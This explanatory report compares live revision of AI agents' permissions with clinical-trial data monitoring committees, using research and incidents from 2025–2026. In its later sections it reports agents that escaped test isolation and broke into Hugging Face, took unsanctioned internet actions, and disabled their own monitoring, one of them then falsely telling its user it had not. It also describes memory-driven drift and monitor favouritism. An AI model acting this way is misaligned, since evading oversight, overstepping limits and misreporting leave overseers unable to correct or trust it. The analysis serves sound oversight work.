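# Independent observers who revise an AI system's permissions during live deployment

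## What it means to change an AI agent's permissions while it works

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as payments, email or code. The organisation that deploys one has to decide what it may do. Under fixed approval, the organisation sets these permissions before deployment and leaves them alone until the next formal review. Under live revision, an observer separate from the agent watches it work and raises or lowers its permissions as evidence comes in, or recommends the change to someone who can make it. The observer can be a person, a committee or a program.

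Older fields have similar practices. In clinical trials, a data monitoring committee reviews results as they accumulate and recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. In computer security, access management covers granting rights to people and software and withdrawing them. Ordinary software rarely needed more than one check of its permissions, at login. *SoK*, a survey of agent security (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), traces the current problem to the habit of checking once and assuming that the program will then behave as designed. That assumption fails for agents because their behaviour depends on what they read while they work. Research on revising agents' permissions live is young, and most of its measurements come from simulations and benchmarks, which are better evidence of how a rule behaves than of how an agent would behave in a real company.

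### Permissions, levels and the ceiling

A permission is a rule that states what kind of action an agent may take, on which resources and up to what limit, such as "may refund orders from the online shop, up to $50 each". Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, separate competence (what an agent can infer or plan) from affordance (the actions its software lets it express) and authority (the effects the surrounding system will permit). An agent can know how to drain an account and have a payment tool capable of doing it, but still lack the authority because the payment service rejects any transfer above $50. Revising permissions during deployment changes the agent's authority without changing its competence.

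An authority level is a named bundle of permissions, ranked from least to most. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, use six, numbered 0 to 5, in a simulation of a rule that moves an agent up and down. Their levels are abstract. The simulator attaches no actual permissions to them, and the choice of permissions falls to whoever deploys the agent. An invented example can fill them in. Suppose an online shop runs a refund agent, which handles customers' complaints, at one of these levels:

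| Level | What the refund agent may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: it is stopped |
| 1 | Read orders |
| 2 | Draft refunds for a person to approve |
| 3 | Issue refunds up to $50 |
| 4 | Issue refunds up to $500 |
| 5 | Issue refunds up to $5,000 |

Ranking an agent's permissions on a single ladder is a simplification. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes authority with eleven components, including value limits, degree of autonomy, the right to delegate and the need for human approval. Two settings may therefore have no natural order. For example, an agent that may pay $500 with a person's approval has a higher limit but less independence than one that may pay $50 without approval. Ranking one above the other requires deciding whether the limit or the independence matters more.

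The authority ceiling is the most authority that the responsible person or organisation has approved, and the observer cannot exceed it. Zhang and Zhang write the ceiling as a set *B* of permitted effects. Whatever authority the running system proposes at time *t*, the agent receives only the part that lies inside the ceiling:

$$P_t = P_t^{\mathrm{prop}} \cap B$$

Only a new grant from the user can replace *B*. If the shop's head of customer service has approved level 4, the observer can set the refund agent anywhere from 0 to 4, but not at 5, however good the agent's record is. Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent's effects then stay inside *B* if every protected action passes through a monitor, the monitor's reading of a request covers everything the action will do, and the agent cannot alter the monitor. These assumptions are demanding, and no measurements support the formal result.

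Below the ceiling, lowering the agent's authority during deployment is tightening and raising it is loosening.

### One turn of the cycle

Say the refund agent starts the week at level 4, its ceiling, and pays refunds of up to $500. The observer, here a finance clerk with a checking program, compares those refunds with the orders and the shop's refund policy. A rule or a person sets the level based on this evidence. An enforcement point then applies the level by allowing or blocking each action at the moment it would take effect. In this shop, the enforcement point sits in front of the payment service. Finally, the clerk records the evidence, the decision and the time, and the agent continues at the current level.

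On Tuesday the clerk finds that nine of the last 40 refunds went to customers who hadn't asked for one. The shop had agreed in advance to lower the agent to level 2 if there were more than three such refunds in 40, so the clerk does. That afternoon the agent tries to pay a customer $120. The enforcement point withholds the payment and sends it to a member of staff as a draft. Customers with valid claims still get their money, but a few hours later.

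The shop is invented, but a similar fault has appeared in an experiment. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer service agent that consulted a stored memory of its past cases. They ran 100 rounds of conversation and gave the agent ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. Nobody had attacked the agent or changed the underlying model. The experiment covered one scenario with one model, so it can't establish how often this happens, but a pre-release test that stopped at round 50 would have given no warning.

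Engineers at the shop delete the misleading memories, and the agent drafts refunds at level 2 for three weeks. Staff approve 290 of 300 drafts unchanged and find small errors in the rest. The clerk raises the agent to level 3, which lets it pay up to $50 alone, and records the 300 drafts as the reason. The head of customer service doesn't have to sign off because level 3 is under the ceiling. The agent can't move to level 4 yet, because approved drafts are good evidence of its judgement when a person will check its work, but weaker evidence of what it does when no one will.

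A program can also do the clerk's job. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a permission system that keeps a trust score for each agent. The score starts at 0.8 and loses 30% of its value with every anomalous outcome. At the default settings, an agent loses its authority to write data after two anomalies in a row. After a third, it loses all remaining authority and goes into an isolated environment.

### Approval, shutdown and retraining

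Live revision is easy to confuse with other ways of controlling an agent, the most familiar of which is approving each action individually. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people keep clicking "approve" but stop paying close attention to what they are approving. A decision about one action also doesn't carry over to the next. Shihab and colleagues likewise distinguish deciding whether an access may go ahead from deciding how much authority a running agent holds. The two can be combined. At level 2, the refund agent needs approval for each action, and live revision determines when it enters that level and when it may leave.

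Users of coding agents already do something close to this by themselves. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a news summary of Anthropic's usage data, experienced users tend to stop approving each step, and the top users let the agent run for more than forty minutes at a stretch. They also interrupt more often when something looks wrong. These users loosen their control during real work, but there is no separate observer, since the person judging the agent also wants the job finished.

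Shutting the agent down is the most restrictive option, and a shop with no other option would have to choose between bad refunds and no refunds. Shajari notes more generally that when an agent's behaviour gets worse, the response can be a lower limit, a narrower range of actions or an added approval instead of a complete shutdown.

Retraining changes what an agent tends to do, while changing its permissions changes which of its actions the surrounding system allows. The difference matters most when retraining only partly works. Shao and colleagues gave further safety training to a model that had become less safe after training itself on tasks it had created. Its rate of safe answers rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before the self-training. An organisation can do both, restricting the agent's permissions while its engineers retrain it. But retraining changes the agent, so the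 evidence that supported its old permissions may no longer apply.

### How a sound permission goes wrong

Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change that can make an earlier permission outdated. Several happen inside the agent, which may get a new model or new instructions, gain a new tool, hand part of its work to a subordinate agent, or save outside text and later treat it as guidance. A tool's code can also change while its name stays the same.

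Shao and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that such changes matter, all of it from benchmarks and models of 2025. One coding agent initially refused 99.4% of harmful requests, but only 54.4% after three rounds of ordinary programming work with the lessons saved in memory. In another test, they gave seven leading models invented histories of past successes and failures in sales, service, medicine and finance. The models then chose actions against the interests of users or their employers in 71.8% of cases on average, compared with none without the histories. Telling the models to treat the memories as references and not as rules reduced this only to 51.4%. When agents built a tool for one task and reused it for a second with a hidden security risk, about two thirds of the runs ended unsafely. An agent with no memory and a fixed set of tools would avoid most of these failures, but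 it would also be less useful.

The other kinds of change on Zhang and Zhang's list can leave the agent itself unchanged. A coding agent that moves from testing a program to publishing it keeps the same model and tools, but its next mistake will affect other people. The safeguards around an agent can also weaken, for instance when someone relaxes an approval policy or turns off logging. Zhang and Zhang have not measured how often any of these changes happen in practice.

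Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that stays the same while its surroundings change. Its owner has tested it in markets with volatility below one bound and liquidity above another, and lets it trade alone. Then a severe disruption breaks both bounds. The agent's model, strategy, prompts, tools and credentials are unchanged. In Shajari's terms, the test results are still valid but no longer applicable, because they don't cover the current market conditions. The grounds for trusting the agent with live orders have lapsed, which is enough reason to revise its permissions without showing that it has become dangerous.

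Shajari ran a version of this in software, with a simulated broker. The owner's ceiling was $30,000 per order throughout. In the normal market, the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. When the market switched to an unfamiliar state, the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent could only propose practice orders for a person to approve. The agent regained its earlier authority when the normal market returned. As a control, Shajari changed an irrelevant detail, the colour theme of a dashboard, and the agent's authority stayed the same.

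A companion test kept the facts the same and varied the owner's policy. After the same disruption, a cautious policy gave the $1,000 limit with no live trading, while a more tolerant one gave a $5,000 limit and kept live trading. The agent's permissions therefore depended on the owner's risk tolerance as well as the evidence. These were scripted tests in which the experimenter set the state of the market directly. They show that the system can adjust permissions in response to evidence as designed, but not whether a monitor would detect a real crash in time.

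### When ability outruns authority

A permission can also become outdated because agents become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered this problem in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes one of its own evaluations, in which agents built on seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge 122 times. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents used that access for unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and has found no resulting real-world harm.

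No agent broke out of its isolated environment. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) interprets the case as one where the agent's available capability exceeded its intended authority, and AISI's account supports that interpretation. The testers had meant "download what you need", but the agents had access to the open internet and no specific instruction against using it in other ways. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models and admits it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

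The case is poor evidence about how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its limits. It is also unclear how far the agents understood that they were acting on the real world. The case is stronger evidence about permissions, because a grant that had seemed reasonable became too wide while its wording stayed the same. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic only after the fact, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during an evaluation, and it no longer grants internet access by default.

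## How independent committees monitor clinical trials

Clinical trials have had independent observers since the 1960s, and the rules for them are much more settled than any yet written for AI agents. A typical trial compares a new treatment with a placebo (a dummy treatment) and may run for years. The sponsor, the company or public body responsible for the trial, appoints a data monitoring committee. The committee's job resembles that of the finance clerk who watched the refund agent, except that the committee recommends changes rather than making them.

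### Why an outsider has to look

In a blinded trial, patients and doctors don't know who gets the treatment and who gets the placebo. The sponsor normally doesn't know either, and nobody who runs the trial sees interim totals for the two groups. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) explains why. It is a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. If people learn halfway through that the treatment is doing badly, doctors may enrol fewer patients, and patients may stop taking their pills or drop out, even if the early difference was only chance. Such changes in behaviour, which ICH considers "impossible to adjust for" afterwards, make the trial's results unreliable.

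Blinding can hide harm, however. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the problem in *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance for sponsors. Some side effects, such as the rare and severe skin reaction Stevens–Johnson syndrome, are so distinctive that a single case is enough for the sponsor's safety staff to suspect the treatment. A heart attack in a trial of older patients is harder to interpret, since some of them would have had one anyway. Only a comparison of heart attacks in the two groups can show whether the treatment is causing them, and blinding keeps that comparison from everyone who runs the trial.

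In 1967 an advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health proposed a formal committee to make such comparisons. According to the FDA's short history, the group thought that someone had to examine the results during a trial to keep patients safe, but that the trial's designers couldn't be fully objective about those results and shouldn't see them. Government agencies were the first to use the committees, in large trials of treatments meant to prevent death or serious illness. Drug companies began using them more widely in the 1990s. US regulations require a committee only for certain emergency research done without every patient's consent, but the FDA strongly recommends one whenever patients risk death or serious illness.

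### Members, charter and meetings

The sponsor usually chooses and pays the committee's members, which looks like a weakness. To address this, the FDA says members should have no other ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. The FDA also warns against intellectual conflicts of interest, so a doctor known for strong views on the treatment is usually a poor choice, even with no money at stake.

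If sponsors applied these restrictions too strictly, they would exclude the people who know most, since leading researchers have usually had some dealings with others in their field. A committee that knows nothing about the trial's history may also misread its data. The FDA therefore accepts some contact between the committee and the people running the trial, as long as those people can attend only certain sessions and see only certain data.

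The charter sets those limits. It lists the questions the committee will address, the dates of its meetings, the data it will receive and the recommendations it may make. Either the sponsor or the committee can draft it, but both have to agree to it. The FDA wants the charter settled before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols. Settling it that early prevents anyone from writing the rules to suit the results.

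Many committees divide their meetings in two. In the open session, they discuss matters that reveal nothing about the treatment's effect, such as recruitment, drop-outs and late data. The sponsor's staff and the trial's doctors can attend, and they often know things about the trial that the committee doesn't. In the closed session, the committee compares the groups' results, and only its members and the statistician who prepared the figures attend. The committee keeps separate minutes for each session. If it wants no changes, its report to the sponsor can be a single sentence recommending that the trial continue as designed.

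The statistician who prepares the figures isn't a member of the committee and has no vote, unlike the committee's own statistician. Both the FDA and ICH think the statistician preparing the figures should come from outside the sponsor and have no part in running the trial. The FDA adds that this statistician must still know the trial well, because the committee depends on their analyses.

The committee looks at evidence of benefit as well as harm. A side effect that would be unacceptable in a useless drug may be tolerable in one that saves lives, so the FDA advises sponsors against giving the committee safety data alone. In the refund agent example, the clerk would likewise be told how many customers got their money promptly, as well as how many refunds were wrong.

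Most reviews end with a recommendation to continue the trial. If the committee is worried, it can recommend stopping the trial, or suspending enrolment until it has resolved its concern. It can also suggest milder changes, such as lowering the dose, excluding a group of patients who seem to be at particular risk, or telling participants about a new danger. Committees usually require less proof of harm than of benefit before they recommend stopping early. The sponsor then decides whether to follow the advice.

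### The ethics board and other groups

Several other groups also watch a trial. The FDA's draft gives them different tasks and different access to the results:

| Group | Main task | Sees results by treatment group? |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics board | Approves the trial beforehand and keeps reviewing its risks | Generally not |
| Steering committee | Oversees the running of the trial, such as recruitment | No |
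| Endpoint committee | Decides whether a reported event, such as a heart attack, meets the trial's definition | No |
| Safety reviewers | Judge whether side effects need reporting to the regulator | Side effects only |
| Data monitoring committee | Weighs benefit against harm and recommends continuing, changing or stopping | Yes |
| Adaptation committee | Applies changes that the sponsor planned in advance | Yes |

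The ethics board, known in the United States as an institutional review board, has to find that a trial's risks are as low as possible and reasonable in relation to its benefits. Its approval is the closest equivalent in a trial to fixed approval of an AI agent, although the board also keeps reviewing the trial after it starts. The board generally doesn't have data broken down by group. If it learns that 40 patients have died, it can't tell whether 20 died in each group or 35 in one of them. It depends on the data monitoring committee to notice any difference between the groups, and on the sponsor or the trial's doctors to pass on what the committee recommends. In trials with serious risks, the FDA wants the ethics board to ask whether such a committee exists.

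The endpoint committee exists because some events are hard to classify. It classifies events without knowing which treatment a patient received. The data monitoring committee shouldn't take over this work, because someone who already knows that one group is doing worse may read a doubtful case differently.

An adaptation committee is useful only in a trial with an adaptive design, where the sponsor plans from the start to change something if the results justify it. For example, a trial might begin with two doses and drop the less promising one halfway through. The data monitoring committee can make this decision itself, and the FDA thinks this works best when the rules for making changes are simple. A separate adaptation committee can have more specialised members and lets the data monitoring committee concentrate on patients' safety. But the two committees then have to share confidential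 information, which is a burden.

### Planning changes before seeing the results

The FDA wants whichever committee is responsible to apply an existing plan, not to search the results for things to change. ICH's E20 guideline likewise covers only changes that the sponsor wrote into the trial's protocol before the trial began. It doesn't cover amendments that a committee proposes because of unexpected results, or changes based entirely on information from outside the trial, but ICH isn't forbidding them.

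The main reason for planning ahead is statistical. If a committee compares several treatments partway through and keeps the one that looks best, it will tend to pick one that has been lucky, and on average the trial will overestimate its effect. Changing the number of patients in response to early results can also, according to ICH, more than double the chance of declaring a useless treatment effective if the final analysis ignores the change. Statisticians can correct for these effects, but the usual methods require planning the change or the analysis in advance.

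Sometimes a trial needs an unplanned change, for instance because another trial of a similar drug has reported a new danger. In that case, the FDA wants the sponsor or the steering committee to propose any change to the protocol, because they haven't seen the results by group and can't have been influenced by them. If patients are in imminent danger, the sponsor should act as fast as it can, without waiting to discuss the change with the FDA.

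A plan also leaves the committee some room for judgement. ICH gives the example of a trial designed to continue with the more effective of two doses. Early results show that both work about equally well, but the higher dose has an unexpected safety problem. A committee that applied the rule mechanically might still keep the higher dose. ICH therefore generally recommends statistical methods that stay valid when the committee departs from the rule, and says the plan should name the factors that could justify a departure.

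Even a well-planned change to a trial can reveal confidential results. If a formula uses the treatment's early effect to set a new number of patients, anyone who knows the formula and the new number can calculate the effect. ICH suggests using only a few possible numbers, so that each could result from a wide range of effects. The details of the rule can go in a confidential appendix to the charter. An AI agent that knew its observer's rule could make a similar inference from a change in its own limits.

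Neither draft had become final by the middle of 2026. *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*, published on 31 July 2026 by Advarra, a company that provides such committees, describes the FDA's draft as not yet in effect. The FDA's 2006 guidance therefore remains in place. ICH's assembly met in June 2026, and a summary by the Swiss medicines regulator, Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, lists only one final guideline, an annex on good clinical practice. The assembly was due to meet again in November, so the status of E20 may have changed since.

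Drug companies have praised ICH's E20 guideline overall but dislike having to justify an adaptive design, which allows a trial to change while it is running. They argue that they would need to do more to defend such a trial than a fixed one (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). ICH holds that changes during a trial add uncertainty about its results, and that the sponsor should show that the benefits outweigh this uncertainty.

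### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors often have extra, irregular heartbeats, and those who do are at higher risk of sudden death. By the late 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats. The *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) acknowledges that nobody knew whether the drugs also prevented deaths. CAST set out to answer that question for three of them: encainide, flecainide and moricizine. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government body, sponsored the trial.

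The patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. They had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms, and their average age was 61, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). Each patient first tried the drugs openly, and only those who responded went on to the blinded stage, where they were randomly assigned a drug or a placebo. Treatment had therefore already worked in everyone who entered the comparison, judged by heartbeats alone. The trial's registry record, reproduced in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, lists 1,727 patients at this stage, with 1,455 in the encainide and flecainide part and 272 in the moricizine part.

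The designers expected 11% of patients to die suddenly over three years. They chose a one-sided statistical test, which can establish that a drug helps but not that it harms. *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, a book of case studies, gives two reasons: proving harm wasn't the trial's main aim, and a monitoring board was unlikely to let the trial run long enough to prove harm to the usual standard. An independent board was due to meet twice a year. Enrolment began in June 1987 and would have continued until June 1990.

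The board reviewed the interim data on 11 April 1989 and was surprised by the results, according to an editorial of that year, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. There had been 56 deaths or non-fatal cardiac arrests among the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, and 22 among about as many patients on the matching placebos. The board recommended stopping both drugs. On 25 April the chairman of the steering committee gave the figures to the press, as the trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported in *Bristol-Myers' Enkaid, Riker's Tambocor Will Be Indicated Only for Life-Threatening Arrhythmias*.

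The final count confirmed the board's judgement. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to a summary in NEJM Journal Watch (1991). Heart rhythm disturbances, which the drugs were meant to prevent, caused two thirds of the deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review from 2026, puts the risk of death from such disturbances at 3.6 times the risk on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 7.9. Even the low end is a large increase for patients who had hardly any symptoms.

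No doctor in the trial could easily have noticed this. Each saw a few deaths among people who had already had a heart attack, which would be expected even without a harmful drug. The patients' heart recordings would have been reassuring because the extra beats had gone, but the beats were only a stand-in for the risk of death. Customer ratings were a similar stand-in in the refund experiment by Shao and colleagues.

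Encainide and flecainide were already on the market, and in response to the result the manufacturers removed milder rhythm disorders from the approved uses on the drugs' labels but kept the life-threatening ones. Jeremy Ruskin, a member of the monitoring board, argued against going further. In an editorial quoted by Pink Sheet, he warned that taking patients with sustained, dangerous rhythm disorders off a drug that had long worked for them was "unwarranted and potentially dangerous". CAST hadn't studied those patients, and evidence for narrowing a permission, like evidence for granting one, has limits. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* similarly criticizes how doctors have since extended the result to kinds of heart disease that the trial never covered.

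The third drug, moricizine, shows how hard it can be to stop only part of a trial. In 1989 its part of the trial had only 272 patients and had produced little evidence either way, and the trial continued with it under the name CAST-II. The investigators also changed the entry rules to find patients at greater risk of serious rhythm disorders, enrolling them between 4 and 90 days after a heart attack, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992). They had to stop this part early as well, in August 1991. The NHLBI's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* gives the reason as excess deaths and cardiac arrests among patients taking moricizine. Continuing was defensible on the data. But two drugs with the same purpose had just proved lethal, which was some reason for suspicion, and a rule that judged each drug only on its own results would have ignored that.

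### Short trials and reluctant sponsors

CAST was to follow its patients for three years, so a board that met twice a year had time to intervene. In a short trial, all the results may be in before a committee can meet, so the FDA doubts that a committee would be much use. If a short trial is risky enough to need one anyway, the FDA suggests pausing before each dose increase so the committee can review the data. Another option is an independent monitor who can work faster than a committee.

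This is a serious limitation for anyone copying the model for AI agents. The refund agent could make a thousand payments before five experts could arrange a call. The pause before a higher dose is easier to copy than the schedule of meetings, because an agent can wait at its current level while someone reviews its record, and most of the extra risk comes only with the next level up.

The sponsor's right to refuse a committee's recommendations is a different kind of weakness. A company that has spent years on a drug has a reason to hope that a bad result is a fluke. It can't ignore a warning, because US rules require it to investigate whether such a finding needs reporting to the FDA. The FDA also recommends that sponsors tell it about all of a committee's safety recommendations, including those about side effects that aren't serious. A sponsor that followed this advice could still reject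 a recommendation, but the FDA would know that the committee had made it.

Refusing the committee's recommendation is also awkward for the sponsor. The sponsor needs some evidence to decide whether the committee is right, but looking at it unblinds the sponsor and makes the results less credible if the trial continues. The FDA advises giving the sponsor only the minimum data it needs for the decision. ICH advises sending the recommendation to designated staff who are separate from the trial team.

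Advarra advises using the charter to set the procedure for disagreements. The charter would say how quickly the sponsor must respond, how it records its reasons for disagreeing, and when it should contact regulators or the ethics board. Advarra sells help with charters, but the advice is sensible, because without such a clause the sponsor would invent the procedure during a dispute in which it has a stake.

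## Who watches an AI agent, and what keeps the watcher independent

An AI agent needs quicker observers than a clinical trial does, and one kind is rarely enough. The main candidates are an automated monitor, the staff of the operator (the organisation that uses the agent), a safety team inside the developer (the company that built the underlying model) and an outside evaluator. They differ roughly as follows:

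| Observer | Speed | Main cost | Access | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated monitor | Seconds to minutes | Computing power for every action it checks | Whatever records its builders connect to it | Misses work outside its coverage; flags acceptable actions |
| Operator's staff | Minutes to days | Wages for every case they read | Customers, orders and company rules, but little of the model | Approve without reading; believe the agent's own account |
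| Developer's safety team | Minutes to weeks | Scarce specialists | The model, its reasoning and its training | Fail to pass on a warning; hesitate to delay their own company's product |
| Outside evaluator | Weeks to months | Specialists, and the risk of leaks | Whatever the developer grants | Sees too little, or sees it too late |

### Who noticed the July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models when the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI both developed and operated the models, and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives enough dates to compare the observers.

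People on an internal team saw the first signs in late May, when they noticed an agent using an improvised message board and some cases of forbidden internet access. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage. Its security team closed the weaknesses it knew about and the tests resumed, but the leaders in charge didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its investigators linked the two events the next day.

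OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it hadn't applied them to these tests. It later concluded that the current version of these monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring using what it learned from the investigation. Even a much weaker monitor would have had some chance of catching the models if OpenAI had applied it to the tests.

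The Next Web argued in September that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had found such breakouts through manual audits and outside researchers, and "not once by automated detection". The alert of 19 July is a partial counterexample, although it came three days after Hugging Face's announcement. Anthropic found its own cases by auditing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's incident became public. Separately, outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki that had been almost dormant for a decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it hadn't told the public. Slow observers were valuable in these cases because they looked where no automated monitor was looking.

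### What an automated monitor covers

OpenAI now monitors its own agents in layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers: probes that read a model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and an automated investigation. People respond after that. This order is efficient if the early layers need little enough computing to run on everything and the later ones see only what looks suspicious. Even so, according to The Next Web, OpenAI has accepted 20% more computing for its new safety monitoring.

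OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, describes a related service for operators that build agents on OpenAI's models. A monitor reviews the agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. Depending on how the operator's software connects to the model, the monitor may be able to stop the agent or only send an alert, and it doesn't cover one common interface at all. An operator could therefore believe that the monitor would stop its agent when it could only send an alert.

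The monitor also works asynchronously, so the agent doesn't wait for its result before acting. The refund agent could send $500 to the wrong customer before the monitor flagged a problem, and stopping the conversation wouldn't bring the money back. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and tells operators to keep human approval for consequential actions.

The shop's own staff may know things that no monitor could discover by reading the agent's reasoning, such as that a customer phoned on Monday to withdraw a complaint. But they can't read every conversation, and they know little about why the model behaved as it did.

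### Checking whether an observer is independent

An operator can check an observer's claim to be independent by finding out who appoints and pays it, whether it receives unfiltered evidence, whether the agent can alter the observer, and whether the two tend to miss the same problems.

Appointment and pay are the easiest to check, because they appear in contracts and organisation charts. Suppose the clerk who watches the refund agent reports to the head of customer service, whose bonus depends on quick refunds. The clerk then has a reason to leave the agent at level 4. Reporting to the finance director would remove that reason, though the finance director would be biased towards paying too little. Trial committees address the same problem with rules on members' financial ties.

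METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, is probably the best-known outside evaluator. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, METR accepts no payment from AI developers and uses donated computing credits. Refusing such payment makes an evaluator more independent, but one that relied on a developer for credits, or for permission to test its next model, would still have a reason to avoid offending that developer.

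Unfiltered evidence is harder to guarantee. The agent's summary of its own work is the easiest record to use, but also the least trustworthy. A product team can also filter evidence without meaning to hide anything, for example by sending the observer only the complaints it considers serious. The shop can test for this by choosing 20 refunds from its bank statement and checking whether they all appear in the clerk's records. If three are missing, the clerk is judging the agent from records that someone else selected.

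Developers filter what the public sees in the same way. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared on 16 September, less than two weeks after the researchers published their report on the wiki, and came with six reports of concerning behaviour. It gives outsiders more information, but OpenAI still chooses what to disclose.

### When an agent can reach its own monitor

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing ordinary engineering work had weakened the monitoring meant to catch their misbehaviour. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One then falsely told its user that it hadn't weakened them. OpenAI says this could be an example of "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent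 pushes too hard on its task, but it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation.

No automatic system stopped either run. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, adds that OpenAI didn't give either case its highest severity rating, the only one that immediately pages its security team.

OpenAI has since changed Auto-Review, an automated reviewer it requires for all internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Auto-Review now has specific instructions to detect and block attempts to disable this monitoring. OpenAI also plans to require a safety case, a reasoned argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of work, and to automatically terminate any work that doesn't meet this requirement. As Zorz notes, Auto-Review was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures. More specific instructions should help, but they still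 depend on one model correctly judging another's actions. An agent without permission to change its monitor's settings can't weaken them through a misunderstanding, even if the reviewer makes a mistake.

The October cases also make an earlier, more reassuring finding out of date. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection started in early 2026, included 25 incidents in which an agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. No agent in these incidents had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could catch all of the incidents if companies used it. By 6 October, two weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, METR was warning that AI systems had started to cover up evidence, and it recommended treating the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security. Zhang and Zhang's proof that an agent stays under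 its ceiling also assumes that the agent can't alter the monitor.

Another safeguard is to make the agent depend on the observer. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping models across the company's research computers. If Control Room itself fails, the models' output stops too. Breaking the system therefore stops the agent, but an accidental fault also stops useful work.

### Models that judge their own family

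Many automated monitors are language models, and a monitor may come from the same family as the agent, such as when a company uses its own models to watch one another. Such a monitor might favour the agent's work or overlook the same mistakes the agent does. Most of the measurements from 2025 and 2026 concern favouritism.

The study closest to the refund agent's job is *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which simulates customer complaints and uses four models to judge how service agents handle them. Every judge favored agents from its own model family most, and all four effects were statistically significant. GPT-5 had the weakest preference for its own family and the smallest biases for or against others.

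Such results are easy to overread, since a judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates the two explanations by comparing a judge's score for its own answer with a "gold" judgment, which stands in for the answer's actual quality:

$$\text{bias} = \text{judge's score for its own answer} - \text{gold score for that answer}$$

Suppose a judge gives its own answer 8 out of 10 and a rival's answer 6. If the gold score for its own answer is also 8, the answer deserved its score and the bias is zero. If the gold score is 6, the judge has added two points. The method depends on accurate gold scores, which are hard to obtain for questions such as whether a refund was fair.

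*Who Judges Matters* (2026) summarises earlier work in which AI judges still favoured models from their own family after a correction for quality, and other work in which judges favoured models that behave like them. Buying the monitor from a different company may therefore help less than it appears to if the two companies' models have become similar.

Other experiments have found no favouritism. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) tested four small models, and none scored its own family above the average for other families. The largest gap was 0.045, and it went against the judge's own family. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), monitors read accounts written by a small Qwen model. A larger Qwen monitor scored 0.605 and 0.840 on two tests, while a monitor from DeepSeek, a different developer, scored 0.615 and 0.857, so sharing a family gave the Qwen monitor no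 advantage. Both tests measured how well the monitors identified the right account, though, which is a different task from deciding whether a model from their own family has done something wrong.

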